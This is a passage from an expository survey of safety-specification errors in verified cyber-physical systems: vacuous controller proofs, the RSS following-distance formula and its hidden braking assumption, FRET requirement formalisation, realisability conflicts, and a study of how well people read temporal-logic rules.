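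| | At the start | After 1 s, if the obstacle stays | After 1 s, in the runs the model keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle's position | 1 m | 1 m | 1.44 m or farther |
| Car's position | 0 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Car's speed | 0 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Distance left | 1 m | 0.1 m | 0.54 m or more |
| Distance needed to stop | 0 m | 0.54 m | 0.54 m |

At the end of every round, the car has still not passed the obstacle, so the invariant holds and the proof succeeds. Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller because its bad decisions force the environment to behave in the car's favor.

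The assumption would be reasonable if it applied only to the moment when an obstacle first appears, but the model applies it again in every round, including rounds in which the car's own acceleration has used up the room. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that the same problem occurs in reactive synthesis, where a program generates a controller from a specification. If the specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the requirement holds", a controller can satisfy it by making the assumptions false.

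The corrected check adds the distance needed to stop from the highest speed the car could reach during the step, with B for the assumed braking:

distance to obstacle ≥ v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2·B)

For the car in the example, this comes to 0 + 1 + 4/6, or about 1.67 metres. Only 1 metre is available, so the controller overrides the request and brakes, which keeps the car stationary. If the obstacle were 1.7 metres away, the check would pass. After a second at 1.8 m/s², the car would have 0.8 metres left and would need 0.54 metres to stop.

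### Making the environment unfriendly

Correcting one controller does not prevent the same mistake in the next model, so Selvaraj and colleagues looked for a condition that an engineer could prove along with the safety requirement. The engineer first states which moves the environment must always be free to make. In the braking example, the obstacle must be free to stay where it is or move farther away. The condition requires the assumptions to permit all of these moves in every state the invariant allows. According to the paper's first theorem, the controller is not exploiting the environment if this condition holds and every round preserves the invariant.

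The original invariant, "the car has not passed the obstacle", fails the condition because it is true of a car 0.1 metres away at 1.8 m/s, and in that state the assumptions do not let the obstacle stay where it is. A better invariant is that the car can still stop in time, or v² ≤ 2·B·distance. With this invariant, the obstacle can always stay where it is, so the condition holds, but the faulty controller fails the induction step. At the start, v² is 0 and 2·B·distance is 2·3·1 = 6, but one second later v² is 3.24 and 2·B·distance is only 0.6.

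In practice, engineers can use the theorem to work out what to look for in an invariant. In this example, the assumption about the obstacle was itself a good invariant.

### The unchallenged controller

The second model keeps the faulty check and adds the assumption that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would carry the car farther in one step than its current braking distance. The environment always leaves at least the braking distance, so the car cannot pass the obstacle during the step, whatever the safety controller does. Selvaraj and colleagues removed the safety controller from the loop, and KeYmaera X still proved that every round preserves the original invariant. They call a safety controller in this position unchallenged. The proof is valid but provides no evidence about the safety controller, which it was meant to verify.

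As printed, the added assumption forbids the nominal controller to request any positive acceleration when the car is standing still, because a standing car has a braking distance of zero. The model starts with the car at rest, so the car never moves in any run. The safety result is therefore close to vacuously true, even though the assumptions do not contradict each other and the model has many runs.

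A common precaution against vacuous proofs is to show that at least one run exists and meets the requirement. This check catches contradictory assumptions, but not assumptions under which the controller never has to intervene, because a run in which the car stands still in front of an obstacle also passes. To rule out that case, the engineer needs to find a run that would violate the requirement if the safety controller were missing.

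The second theorem gives a way to do this. The engineer looks for a state that satisfies the invariant and from which the environment and the nominal controller can make choices that break it. The invariant has to take the requested acceleration into account, because the car has not moved yet and only the request is bad. The engineer must also show that the car's motion does not restore the invariant afterwards. If both conditions hold, at least one run challenges the safety controller. Removing the safety controller and proving directly that something can go wrong would be simpler, but Selvaraj and colleagues expect this to be hard for large models. Splitting the proof into parts also helps the engineer see which assumption is too strong.

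The table gives their results for the two faulty models and the corrected one.

| Model | Invariant | Extra condition | Provable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting controller | Has not passed the obstacle | None | Yes | The obstacle has to move away |
| Exploiting controller | Has not passed the obstacle | Obstacle may always stay | No | Invariant too weak |
| Exploiting controller | Can still stop in time | Obstacle may always stay | No | The controller breaks the invariant |
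| Unchallenged controller | Has not passed the obstacle | None | Yes | The assumptions do all the work |
| Unchallenged controller | Has not passed the obstacle | Some run needs the controller | No | The invariant holds without the controller |
| Corrected controller | Has not passed the obstacle | None | Yes | |
| Corrected controller | Has not passed the obstacle | Both | No | Invariant too weak |
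| Corrected controller | Can still stop in time | Both | Yes | |

All three models are provable without the extra conditions, so an engineer could not tell them apart. Adding the conditions leaves only the corrected model provable, and only with the stronger invariant. The drawback, shown in the second-last row, is that a failed proof may mean only that the engineer needs a stronger invariant, as with the DLR tool.

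The conditions are also fairly weak. The first theorem depends on the engineer's list of moves, which in this example doesn't include a parked van starting to roll towards the car. The second requires only one run that challenges the controller, so assumptions that rule out all but one hard case would still satisfy it.

More importantly, both conditions test only whether the parts of a model fit together, not whether its assumptions are true on a road. The perception software may report a pedestrian too late for the car to stop, and a car with worn tyres may not be able to brake at 3 m/s² on wet leaves. Engineers can monitor some assumptions while the car drives, but Selvaraj and colleagues warn that this would not make the exploiting controller safe, because the car would already have accelerated too far by the time the monitor detected that the assumption about the obstacle was false. In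 the unchallenged model, a fallback might brake unnecessarily.

Selvaraj and colleagues present the example as realistic but report no car with either error. Their study shows how such errors can arise but does not estimate how common they are.

### A following distance with a condition inside its proof

The corrected braking check is a special case of a much better known formula. In 2017 Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that a car which follows the rules will never cause an accident, although other drivers may still crash into it. The rule for following another car in the same lane sets a minimum distance:

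d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_f while the rear car is still accelerating. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers. If the front car is standing still, the last term is zero and the formula is the corrected check from the braking example, with the response time in place of the time step.

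*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives typical values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_r and 8 m/s² for b_f. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the minimum distance is 7.5 + 0.09 + 81.92 − 39.06, or about 50 metres.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is sufficient if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, because the distance between them is then smallest at either the beginning or the end. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this condition, b_r < b_f, in the middle of their proof but leave it out of their lemma, which is what a programmer would copy. After the proof, they add that b_r can be set higher for a robotic car because it can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. An engineer who follows this advice gets closer to values for which the proof fails, and might reach them if the car ahead has poor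 brakes.

### The collision in the middle of braking

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found the missing case while modelling the formula for a table of safe distances. If the rear car has better brakes, its calculated position can be ahead of the front car's for part of the manoeuvre and behind it again when both have stopped. The formula counts this as safe, even though real cars would have crashed.

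In one entry in their table, both cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The rear car takes half a second to respond and may accelerate at 0.3 g in that time, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The front car brakes at 0.3 g and the rear car, once it responds, at 0.4 g. The original formula gives −4 metres, so the minimum distance is zero and the rear car may drive right up to the front car's bumper. If the rear car is following 2 metres behind when the front car brakes, they collide about a second later, with a difference in speed of around 2.5 m/s.

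The repair is to calculate how much the gap shrinks before the two cars reach the same speed. During the response time it shrinks by

(v_r − v_f)·ρ + (a + b_f)·ρ²/2

and the rear car is then faster by D = v_r − v_f + (a + b_f)·ρ. If it brakes harder than the front car, the gap shrinks by a further D²/(2·(b_r − b_f)) before the speeds match. Koopman and colleagues require the rear car to keep at least the sum of these two amounts, or the original distance if that is longer. In the example the sum is 0.74 + 4.41, or about 5.2 metres.

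A simpler way to stay safe is to enter a value for b_r no higher than b_f, because a car that brakes harder than the entered value will stop sooner. However, with both values at 0.3 g the formula gives a minimum distance of 25.7 metres, whereas the repair allows the car to follow 20 metres closer.

The repaired formula also has an unstated assumption, that both cars are still moving when their speeds match. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches one at 2 m/s. The response time is half a second, acceleration is 3 m/s², and braking is 4 m/s² for the rear car and 3 m/s² for the front car. The front car stops within a second, and the original formula correctly gives about 67 metres. The repaired formula gives 230 metres because it treats the front car as reversing at increasing speed for another 20 seconds. This error is on the safe side, but a car that obeyed the formula would brake far too early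 for slow traffic.

Koopman and colleagues describe the mid-braking collision as an edge case outside the scope of the original analysis, and say they confirmed the formula for common situations. Their paper was partly the developers' own response to the problem, since Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed Weast.

Later formal work kept the original formula and stated the condition explicitly. Hasuo lists it among the formula's assumptions, calls it "crucial", and shows why by working through the four ways the two cars' speeds can develop. Hasuo also reads b_r as the rear car's hardest *comfortable* braking and b_f as the front car's emergency braking, so b_r will nearly always be lower. Koopman and colleagues read b_r as the least braking the rear car is capable of, which could be higher than b_f. The formula's safety can therefore depend on how an engineer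 interprets b_r.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the rule in KeYmaera X with the condition as an explicit precondition. Their invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car and would also stop behind it. The machine-checked proof has a clear advantage over the one on paper. The theorem is false without the condition, so a sound prover cannot verify it until someone adds the condition to the statement, where an engineer using the theorem will see it.

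### Other faults that readers found in the same rules

An earlier version of the distance formula mistakenly treated the rear car as travelling for the whole response time at the speed it reaches only at the end. Braun (2018) explains in *Minimum safe distance* that this made the distance too long by a·ρ²/2, which is less than half a metre for typical values. Thusitha Parakrama, an engineer at the parts supplier Mobis, noticed the mistake and posted it on LinkedIn. Braun, who thinks well of the project, concludes that even in simple mathematics "you have to take care of every single term".

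Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, found further problems when they translated the rules into precise definitions. The original rules allow for a delay before a car reacts, but assume that it always has the other car's current speed and position. They argued informally that if this information also arrives late, cars that follow the rules can crash. They also objected that the rules never allow a rear car to move again once it has stopped in a dangerous situation. The current text of the single-lane rule forbids the car to move only while the situation is still dangerous.

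People found all of these problems by reading the formula closely or trying to restate it, not through a failed test of a car. They could do this because Mobileye had published the formula.

### Are the assumptions true on the road?

Even when the formula is right, the guarantee depends on the values engineers put into it. Koopman and colleagues list events that would break the assumptions. The front car might slide backwards down an icy hill, or stop far faster than its brakes allow because a boulder has fallen in front of it. The rear car's brakes may be hot or wet. The road may suddenly become slippery, for example because a lorry has spilled its load of slime eels.

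Assuming the worst conditions everywhere is impractical because people would not accept a car that left 700 metres on a dry road. In their table for cars at 25 m/s, the minimum distance ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car has poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small regions, such as flat dry pavement or a steep icy road, and proving a safe distance for each. The car then has to work out which region it is in. They admit that this might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but it lets engineers test how often the car picks the wrong region instead of relying on a long list of hidden assumptions. It does not make the right region any easier to identify. If a car classifies an icy road as dry pavement,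 it will keep the distance for dry pavement, and the proof for that distance, though correct, will not apply to the road it is on.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Those papers often leave assumptions about sensing and perception vague and rarely state those about neural networks. For a car, these are probably the assumptions that matter most, because the braking model treats the obstacle's position as known.

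Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured how well a proof fits real driving software. The study covered the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that steers a vehicle along a planned path. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that a simplified vehicle stays within a set tolerance of its target points, provided that its control commands meet certain constraints. The model discards commands that do not meet them, just as the braking model discards obstacle positions. Ishii then recorded the actual software driving a route on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in two simulators, and checked the recordings against the constraints. The software reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s. This is a good way to find out whether a proof excludes things the software really does, but it covers only the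 recorded runs, and a simulator also rests on assumptions.

Automatic checks for vacuous proofs are also used in mathematics, where language models now translate theorems into a form that a computer can verify. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder. If the old proof still works, it never depended on the statement, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The project added the check after a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals turned out to have contradictory assumptions, even though a translation back into ordinary mathematics had looked faithful. The same check would catch a driving model with contradictory assumptions, but it would miss the unchallenged controller, because that proof depends on the requirement even though it does not depend on the controller.

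*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) reports that language models are starting to write proofs for KeYmaera X as well. Selvaraj and colleagues had already cautioned that a program that searches for invariants may need to consider more than the final requirement. For the faulty braking controller, a search that stops at the first invariant the prover accepts could easily return "the car has not passed the obstacle".

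## Conflicts and gaps found when requirements are made formal

Engineers can find specification errors while turning a requirement into a formula, before anyone attempts a proof. "The drone shall respond promptly to a low battery" can pass a review because each reader fills in the details without noticing. A formula must include those details, so someone has to decide what counts as low and as prompt, and what the drone should do if it is over a crowd. Some teams that have formalized requirements for aircraft, robots and cars list the errors they found, while others report only that the exercise helped.

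### A sentence with five fields

Many of these teams used the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an open-source program from NASA. Its users write in FRETISH, a restricted form of English that Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, describe as having "precise, unambiguous meaning". Each sentence has up to five fields, arranged around the word "shall":

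| Field | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode of operation in which the rule applies | In flight mode |
| Condition | The circumstances that call for a response | whenever battery_low |
| Component | The part of the system that must respond | Autopilot (shall) |
| Timing | When the response is due | immediately |
| Response | What must then be true | satisfy descending |

In a FRET requirement, only the component and response fields are compulsory (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025, *Adventures in FRET and Specification*). FRET matches the combination of fields to a template and produces a temporal-logic formula. It also gives the requirement's meaning in words and in a diagram, and lets the user simulate the formula.

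In FRET, "whenever" requires the response at every moment the condition holds, while "upon" requires it only at the moment the condition becomes true. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised the requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. One rule is that, upon losing track of the user, the robot shall immediately stop moving. The formula FRET generated requires the robot to be still only at the moment it loses track of the user. It allows the robot to move again one step later, even if it still cannot locate the user, though another requirement may rule this out.

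An empty timing field is riskier, because FRET then defaults to "eventually". A monitor for such a requirement can never raise an alarm, as with the take-off rule that had lost its 40-second window. Farrell and colleagues found that the timing was either "eventually" or left blank in 14 of 42 requirements for an aircraft engine, 13 of 28 for a rover and 17 of 20 for a robot that grasps space debris. A missing deadline may be acceptable for some of these, such as the goal of grasping the debris.

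### From a sentence to a monitor in flight

FRET can export its formulas as contracts for a model checker, a program that explores every behaviour of a model and returns a counterexample if one breaks a rule. It can also export them to Copilot, a NASA language for writing monitors. Like Lola, Copilot works on streams of values. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to build such monitors into ICAROUS, NASA's software for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The operator would enter the safety rules before the flight, and a translator called Ogma would help turn them into C code that checks the rules during flight.

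They follow one rule through the whole chain. In flight mode, the drone must always satisfy

`horizontal_intruder_distance > 250 | vertical_intruder_distance > 50`

where the distances to the other aircraft are in feet and the bar means "or". Elsewhere, Dutle and colleagues describe the same setting as 250 feet horizontally *and* 50 feet vertically. Most readers would take the two phrases to mean the same, but a monitor that used "and" would raise an alarm about an airliner 30,000 feet directly overhead, because its horizontal distance is zero.

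The formula also covers only one other aircraft. FRET cannot express "for every aircraft", a limitation that Farrell and colleagues encountered in two of their projects. Suppose a programmer works around this by giving the monitor the smallest horizontal distance and the smallest vertical distance to any nearby aircraft. With one aircraft 2,000 feet overhead and another level with the drone but three miles away, both smallest distances are close to zero. The monitor would then report a violation, although the drone is well clear of both aircraft.

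Dutle and colleagues also propose generating some rules automatically from ICAROUS's existing settings. For example, a maximum altitude in the settings file would become a rule never to fly above it. This saves work, but the rules check only that the drone obeys its settings, not that the settings are right. The report describes work in progress and lists no errors in requirements.

### Rules that agree until two things happen at once

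A drone might have two rules, "When the battery is low, descend at once" and "Over a crowd, never descend". Each is sensible, and the drone can follow both on most flights, but they conflict if the battery runs low over a crowd.

| Battery low? | Over a crowd? | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Descend or stay up |
| Yes | No | Descend |
| No | Yes | Stay up |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing that satisfies both rules |

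The rules are consistent, because at least one run satisfies both, such as a flight with a full battery over an empty field. They are not realisable, because no drone can satisfy both when the inputs in the last row arrive. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) gives a smaller example. A component takes in a whole number and must put out a whole number half as large. This is possible for 2, so the requirement is consistent, but impossible for 3, so it is not realisable.

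Requirements can therefore pass a consistency check and still be impossible to implement. In *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015) asked six teams of graduate students to specify the software of a microwave oven and prove three safety requirements from the rules for its parts. All six teams succeeded, but by the researchers' count only one had written rules that could be implemented. Another team required the cooking time to count down while the oven was cooking, and to stay unchanged while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. An early version of the researchers' tool, AGREE, had found these rules consistent.

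The proofs succeeded partly because of the conflicts. A proof about the whole oven takes the rules for its parts as given, so if two rules contradict each other in some situation, the safety requirement is vacuously true there. The contradiction is in the parts' guarantees, not in the engineer's assumptions about their surroundings. Gacek and colleagues add that engineers who want to complete a proof can end up changing the rules for a part until nobody can build it.

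### How a checker finds the conflict

Gacek and colleagues' realisability checker uses the same solver, Z3, as the DLR tool, and a similar form of induction. It works roughly as follows:

1. It looks for a permitted starting state, and inputs that the assumptions allow, for which no output satisfies every rule. If it finds them, it reports a conflict.
2. Otherwise it considers every state, including ones that no real run reaches, and tries to show that an acceptable output always exists. If it succeeds, the rules are realisable.
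3. If neither step settles the matter, it repeats both with runs that are one step longer.

For the drone, the checker stops at the first step and returns "battery low, over a crowd". Some conflicts appear only in longer runs. Suppose the first rule instead requires the drone to descend either when the battery becomes low or one step later. If the battery becomes low over a crowd, the drone can wait, so the first search finds no conflict. If the crowd is still below at the next step, the first rule requires the drone to descend and another rule forbids it. The checker finds this conflict when it searches runs that are one step longer.

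The method can also report a conflict that a good design would avoid. If the delayed rule is kept and the battery is assumed never to become low over a crowd, a drone that always descends immediately satisfies both rules. But the checker still reports a conflict, because a drone that waits one step could drift over a crowd and then be stuck. An exact check would have to determine whether, for every input, there is an output such that, for every next input, there is another output, and so on. Solvers cannot handle such long chains, so Gacek and colleagues accepted the risk of false reports. The checker classified 11 of 20 components as realisable and 7 as unrealisable, and ran out of time on 2. The researchers confirmed all seven conflicts by hand.

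A repair that passes the checker may still be wrong. If the engineer gives the crowd rule priority, every row of the table has an acceptable action, but a drone with a low battery over a crowd will hover until the battery is empty and then fall on the people below. Assuming that the battery never becomes low over a crowd also removes the conflict from the specification, but the conflict can still occur in flight unless something on the aircraft makes the assumption true. A better rule might require the drone to keep enough charge to leave the crowd, but the checker cannot suggest it.

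### A gain of both 0 and 1

Backes and colleagues studied the flight control system of a simulated NASA transport aircraft. Other researchers had written its requirements to resemble those needed for aircraft certification. Four computers each send a signal to the actuators that move a control surface. If one computer fails, the other three multiply their signals by 4/3 so the average stays the same. The team wrote 32 formal guarantees and checked them with AGREE. They describe errors from three stages of the work but do not give a total number.

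Backes and colleagues found one error while writing the formulas. A table defines how to combine readings from four sensors. If the range of the readings is smaller than the tolerance, the computer averages all four, and if it is larger, the computer averages the middle two. If the range equals the tolerance, no rule applies, and the selected value could be anything. As printed, the table also has no rule for two good readings that differ by more than the tolerance. Backes and colleagues do not mention this gap, which another requirement may fill.

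Comparing a requirement with the design meant to satisfy it revealed a second error. The requirement was to use the equivalent value from a third instrument if two matching sensors disagreed. Suppose the sensors show pitch angles of 2 and 6 degrees, and the third instrument shows 5.8. The requirement gives 5.8, but the design averaged the two values that agreed, 5.8 and 6, and gave 5.9. The system experts judged that the design was right and the requirement should change.

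Backes and colleagues say that when a component failed to meet a requirement, they often changed the requirement. This is reasonable if somebody has judged the design on its merits, as happened here. It would be dangerous as a habit, because a requirement that engineers always adjust to fit the design can't reveal mistakes in the design.

The third error is a conflict like the battery-and-crowd one. When an actuator command has failed permanently, the computer must set it to 0, which the team formalised as a gain (multiplier) of 0. When the computer's data link to the others has failed, it must set the gain to 1. If both happen, the gain has to be both 0 and 1. The engineers who drafted the requirements and those who formalised them all missed this, but the realisability check found it. The repair gives the actuator-failure rule priority. It also removes a wider conflict in the printed formulas,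 where the rule for normal operation had no exceptions, so it required a gain of at least 1 even after an actuator had failed.

Gacek and colleagues report a related conflict from the same system. The gain must be 0 if the data link reports that the component that sets the gain has failed, and 1 if the link itself has failed. They resolve the conflict by assuming that a failed link will not send such a report. The priority rule looks safer because it works even if a failed link does send one.

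Some of the original requirements were hard to formalise. One required the aircraft to keep a certain Cooper-Harper rating (a pilot's judgement of how easy it is to fly) after two simultaneous failures. The team replaced this with two precise properties that they considered necessary for it, including one that the average signal to each actuator stays within limits. An aircraft whose controls have stopped moving could satisfy that property, so the proof covers much less than the original requirement.

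The published text also contains errors. As worded, the second replacement property requires that the number of computers with a *failed* output component can only decrease, so computers could recover but never fail. The formula beneath it correctly applies this to the number of *valid* signals. Another formula limits each signal to 3/4 of its normal maximum when three computers are working, although the gain rule implies 4/3. These are probably misprints, but they show how easily a sentence and its formula can disagree, even in a study of that problem.

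### What the engine requirements left out

*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes work with an industrial research centre on the software that controls an airliner's engine. The team started with 14 requirements in English and 20 outlines of test cases, and met the company's engineers about once a month for ten months. They wrote each requirement as one FRETISH sentence, then used the meetings to add 28 more detailed sentences, for a total of 42.

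The first requirement is that the engine must meet "control objectives", such as limits on overshoot, "under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands". In the first FRETISH version, each of these phrases became a single true-or-false variable. That made it obvious how little the phrases specified, so the researchers asked what each one meant. A sensor fault meant a reading too far from its normal value, or no reading at all. The control objectives were given as three examples after an "e.g.", but the company had no others in mind.

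The meetings also uncovered a condition missing from the English text. The controller has to meet these objectives only from when the measured value differs from the target by more than one threshold until the difference falls below another. Farrell and colleagues say they at first misunderstood some of the text. A programmer working alone could have misread it in the same way, and a test based on the same misreading would have passed.

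The company's engineers checked the new sentences for errors and omissions, but some of the published ones still look doubtful. One formal requirement applies when a reading is more than an amount R from its normal value, while the matching test outline describes a reading at most R per cent away. If both are printed correctly, a test with a reading inside that band does not exercise the requirement. The formal version of "tracking pilot commands" includes the condition "if there is pilot input, the thrust setting is V2". That condition is also true when the pilot does nothing, a case that a separate requirement is supposed to cover.

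An engineer at the company said FRET was useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement. The study supports this, since most of the added detail came from the discussions rather than existing documents. The study does not count the ambiguities or show that any of them would have led to faulty software.

### Case studies that name few errors or none

Farrell and colleagues' 2025 review covers two robots as well as the engine. One is a rover that drives across a grid map to inspect unexpectedly hot places. The team derived the rover's 28 requirements from a hazard analysis, done with a tool for building assurance cases, and then checked models of the rover against them. One requirement is that the battery level always stays above zero. Software alone cannot guarantee this, because a rover too far from its charger will run out of power whatever the software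 does. The requirement therefore needs an assumption about distances or power use, which the review does not discuss. The review reports no errors in the rover's requirements.

The other robot is an arm that catches spent rocket stages in orbit, where engineers can't easily reach it after a failure. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) is the original study. Developers had nearly finished the software before anyone wrote detailed requirements for verifying it. The team formalised 20 requirements and built monitors from them, which they ran in simulation and on a physical test bed. According to the 2025 review, the monitors "identified bugs in the requirements", which the team then fixed, but the review does not describe them. More detail would have been useful, because this is the only case here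 in which running a monitor exposed errors in the requirements themselves.

One of the published rules, which requires that the spacecraft's position never equal the target's, shows what such an error might look like. If the aim is to prevent a collision, the rule is far too weak. Two objects several metres across will collide long before their centres coincide, and two measured positions will almost never match exactly, so the monitor would probably fail to detect a collision. A minimum distance would work better, although it would have to allow for capture.

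Researchers at NASA have also applied FRET to larger sets of requirements. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, by Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, applies it to ten industrial control problems, each with a model and requirements in English. One requirement does not specify whether its response is due every time the conditions hold ("whenever") or only when they become true ("upon"). *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis* describes a way to translate a model checker's counterexamples back to the level of the requirements, to make such analyses easier to use. *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, by Pressburger, Katis and colleagues (2023), reports a similar effort for an aircraft that takes off vertically and then cruises like an aeroplane.

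### Two driving modes at once

Two reports on a BMW system for highly automated driving describe gaps found by model checking without FRET. The car has two sets of controls and must keep driving if part of one fails. Seven linked state machines decide whether it uses its normal mode or one of three fallback modes. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020) checked 48 single failures and 2,256 ordered pairs of failures. They found one situation that the specification did not cover, in which a communication bus recovers at a particular moment and two driving modes become active at once.

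The researchers call this failure theoretical and take the lack of other failures as a sign that the system is mature. BMW was already testing the car on the road, where a fault that depends on such exact timing would rarely appear.

One of their printed formulas shows how much can depend on the meaning of a variable. It is supposed to stop the car from switching back and forth between modes:

□((FB1 → ¬FB2) ∧ (FB2 → ¬FB1) ∧ ((FB1 ∨ FB2) → ¬NO))

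FB1 and FB2 stand for two fallback modes and NO for normal operation. The formula alone doesn't show whether FB1 is true only while the first fallback mode is active or stays true afterwards. In the first case, the formula only forbids two modes at the same time, so a car that alternates between them every second satisfies it. In the second case, the formula forbids the switching. A companion report, *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020), describes variables that stay true, so the team probably checked the right property.

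Fritzsch and colleagues also found that the specification required the car to withstand any two failures but did not fully define whether their order mattered or whether overlapping failures counted differently from successive ones. The team agreed on four assumptions to fill the gap. One is that each failure happens only once in a run, which excludes a loose connector that fails, recovers and fails again.

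### A realisability check in 2026

Chakraborty and colleagues recently tested FRET's own realisability checker in their robot-assisted dressing study. They began with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis, then split some and merged others that meant the same thing, which left 117 distinct FRETISH sentences. An expert on the robot drew on laboratory experience to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. Such numbers make a requirement checkable, but validation is still needed to determine whether 30 seconds is soon enough.

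The checker found two conflicts involving the same rule, which requires the robot to confirm any ambiguous or risky command immediately. But if the user's speech is incomplete, or background noise drowns it out, the robot must use another means of communication, such as a gesture, before it confirms. When a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot has no time to do this. The researchers propose changing the immediate-confirmation rule to require the other means of communication first. They ran the check again but do not report the result.

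In four of the six categories of requirement, the checker also reported problems at the first moment of operation, which the researchers attributed to missing assumptions about how the robot starts. Some checks timed out and one crashed. The tool ignores probabilities, so it treated "with a probability above 0.9" as "always". The researchers checked each category separately, so they would have missed any conflict between rules in different categories, such as a safety rule and a communication rule.

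## Experiments on whether people and language models get specifications right

A realisability checker can find rules that conflict, but somebody still has to judge whether the repaired rules are what people want. Advocates of temporal logic often claim that people can read its formulas well enough to do this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone other than its own authors. They then tested it themselves.

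### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

The participants were 62 adults, most of them probably from MIT's pool of public volunteers. The researchers also emailed formal-methods groups to recruit experts. Each question showed a small grid map and a rule for the blue team, written in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as position. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. Participants judged whether *every* path that satisfied the rule would win.

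A simple rule of this kind might be

◇[0,20] at_flag ∧ ◇[0,30] at_home

A player who starts at home can satisfy this rule without winning: "At some moment in the first 20 steps the player is at the flag, and at some moment in the first 30 steps the player is at home." The second half is true before anyone moves, so walking to the flag and staying there satisfies the rule. Most readers will instead picture someone fetching the flag and carrying it back.

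Participants could answer that the rule was valid, that it was invalid because no path could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some path that satisfied it would lose. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the rules were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged about 50%.

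That comparison is a little harsh, because 45% understates how well people told good rules from bad ones. A participant who correctly rejected a rule but gave the wrong reason scored nothing for that answer. Guessing among the three answers would have given 33%. Participants also differed in ability. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 points if everyone had had the same 45% chance on every question.

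### Approval and confidence

Participants usually judged valid rules correctly and rules that allowed blue to lose incorrectly, by a large margin in both cases. In a safety review, wrongly approving a rule is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rule permits a failure. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. One winning path shows only that a good plan can satisfy the rule, whereas a rule is valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins.

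Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher. The correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean that the rankings by familiarity and by score agreed perfectly. The researchers lowered some participants' ratings of their own familiarity because a few had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. After this correction, only 13 people had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and their scores varied widely.

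Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The difference was statistically detectable but tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and the researchers detected no difference between their confidence in right and wrong answers, although the group was too small to rule out a modest one. A reviewer's certainty that a formula is right may therefore be very weak evidence that it is.

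Siu and colleagues also presented the rules in two other formats, as English text with the symbols spelled out and nested parts indented, and as a decision tree. Neither made a significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. If the three formats came up equally often, each received about 620 answers, so a large advantage would probably have shown up, but one of a few percentage points might not have. The result is not very surprising, because translating "◇" as "eventually" saves the reader from remembering a symbol but not from having to imagine every path the rule allows.

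### Asking people to draw examples

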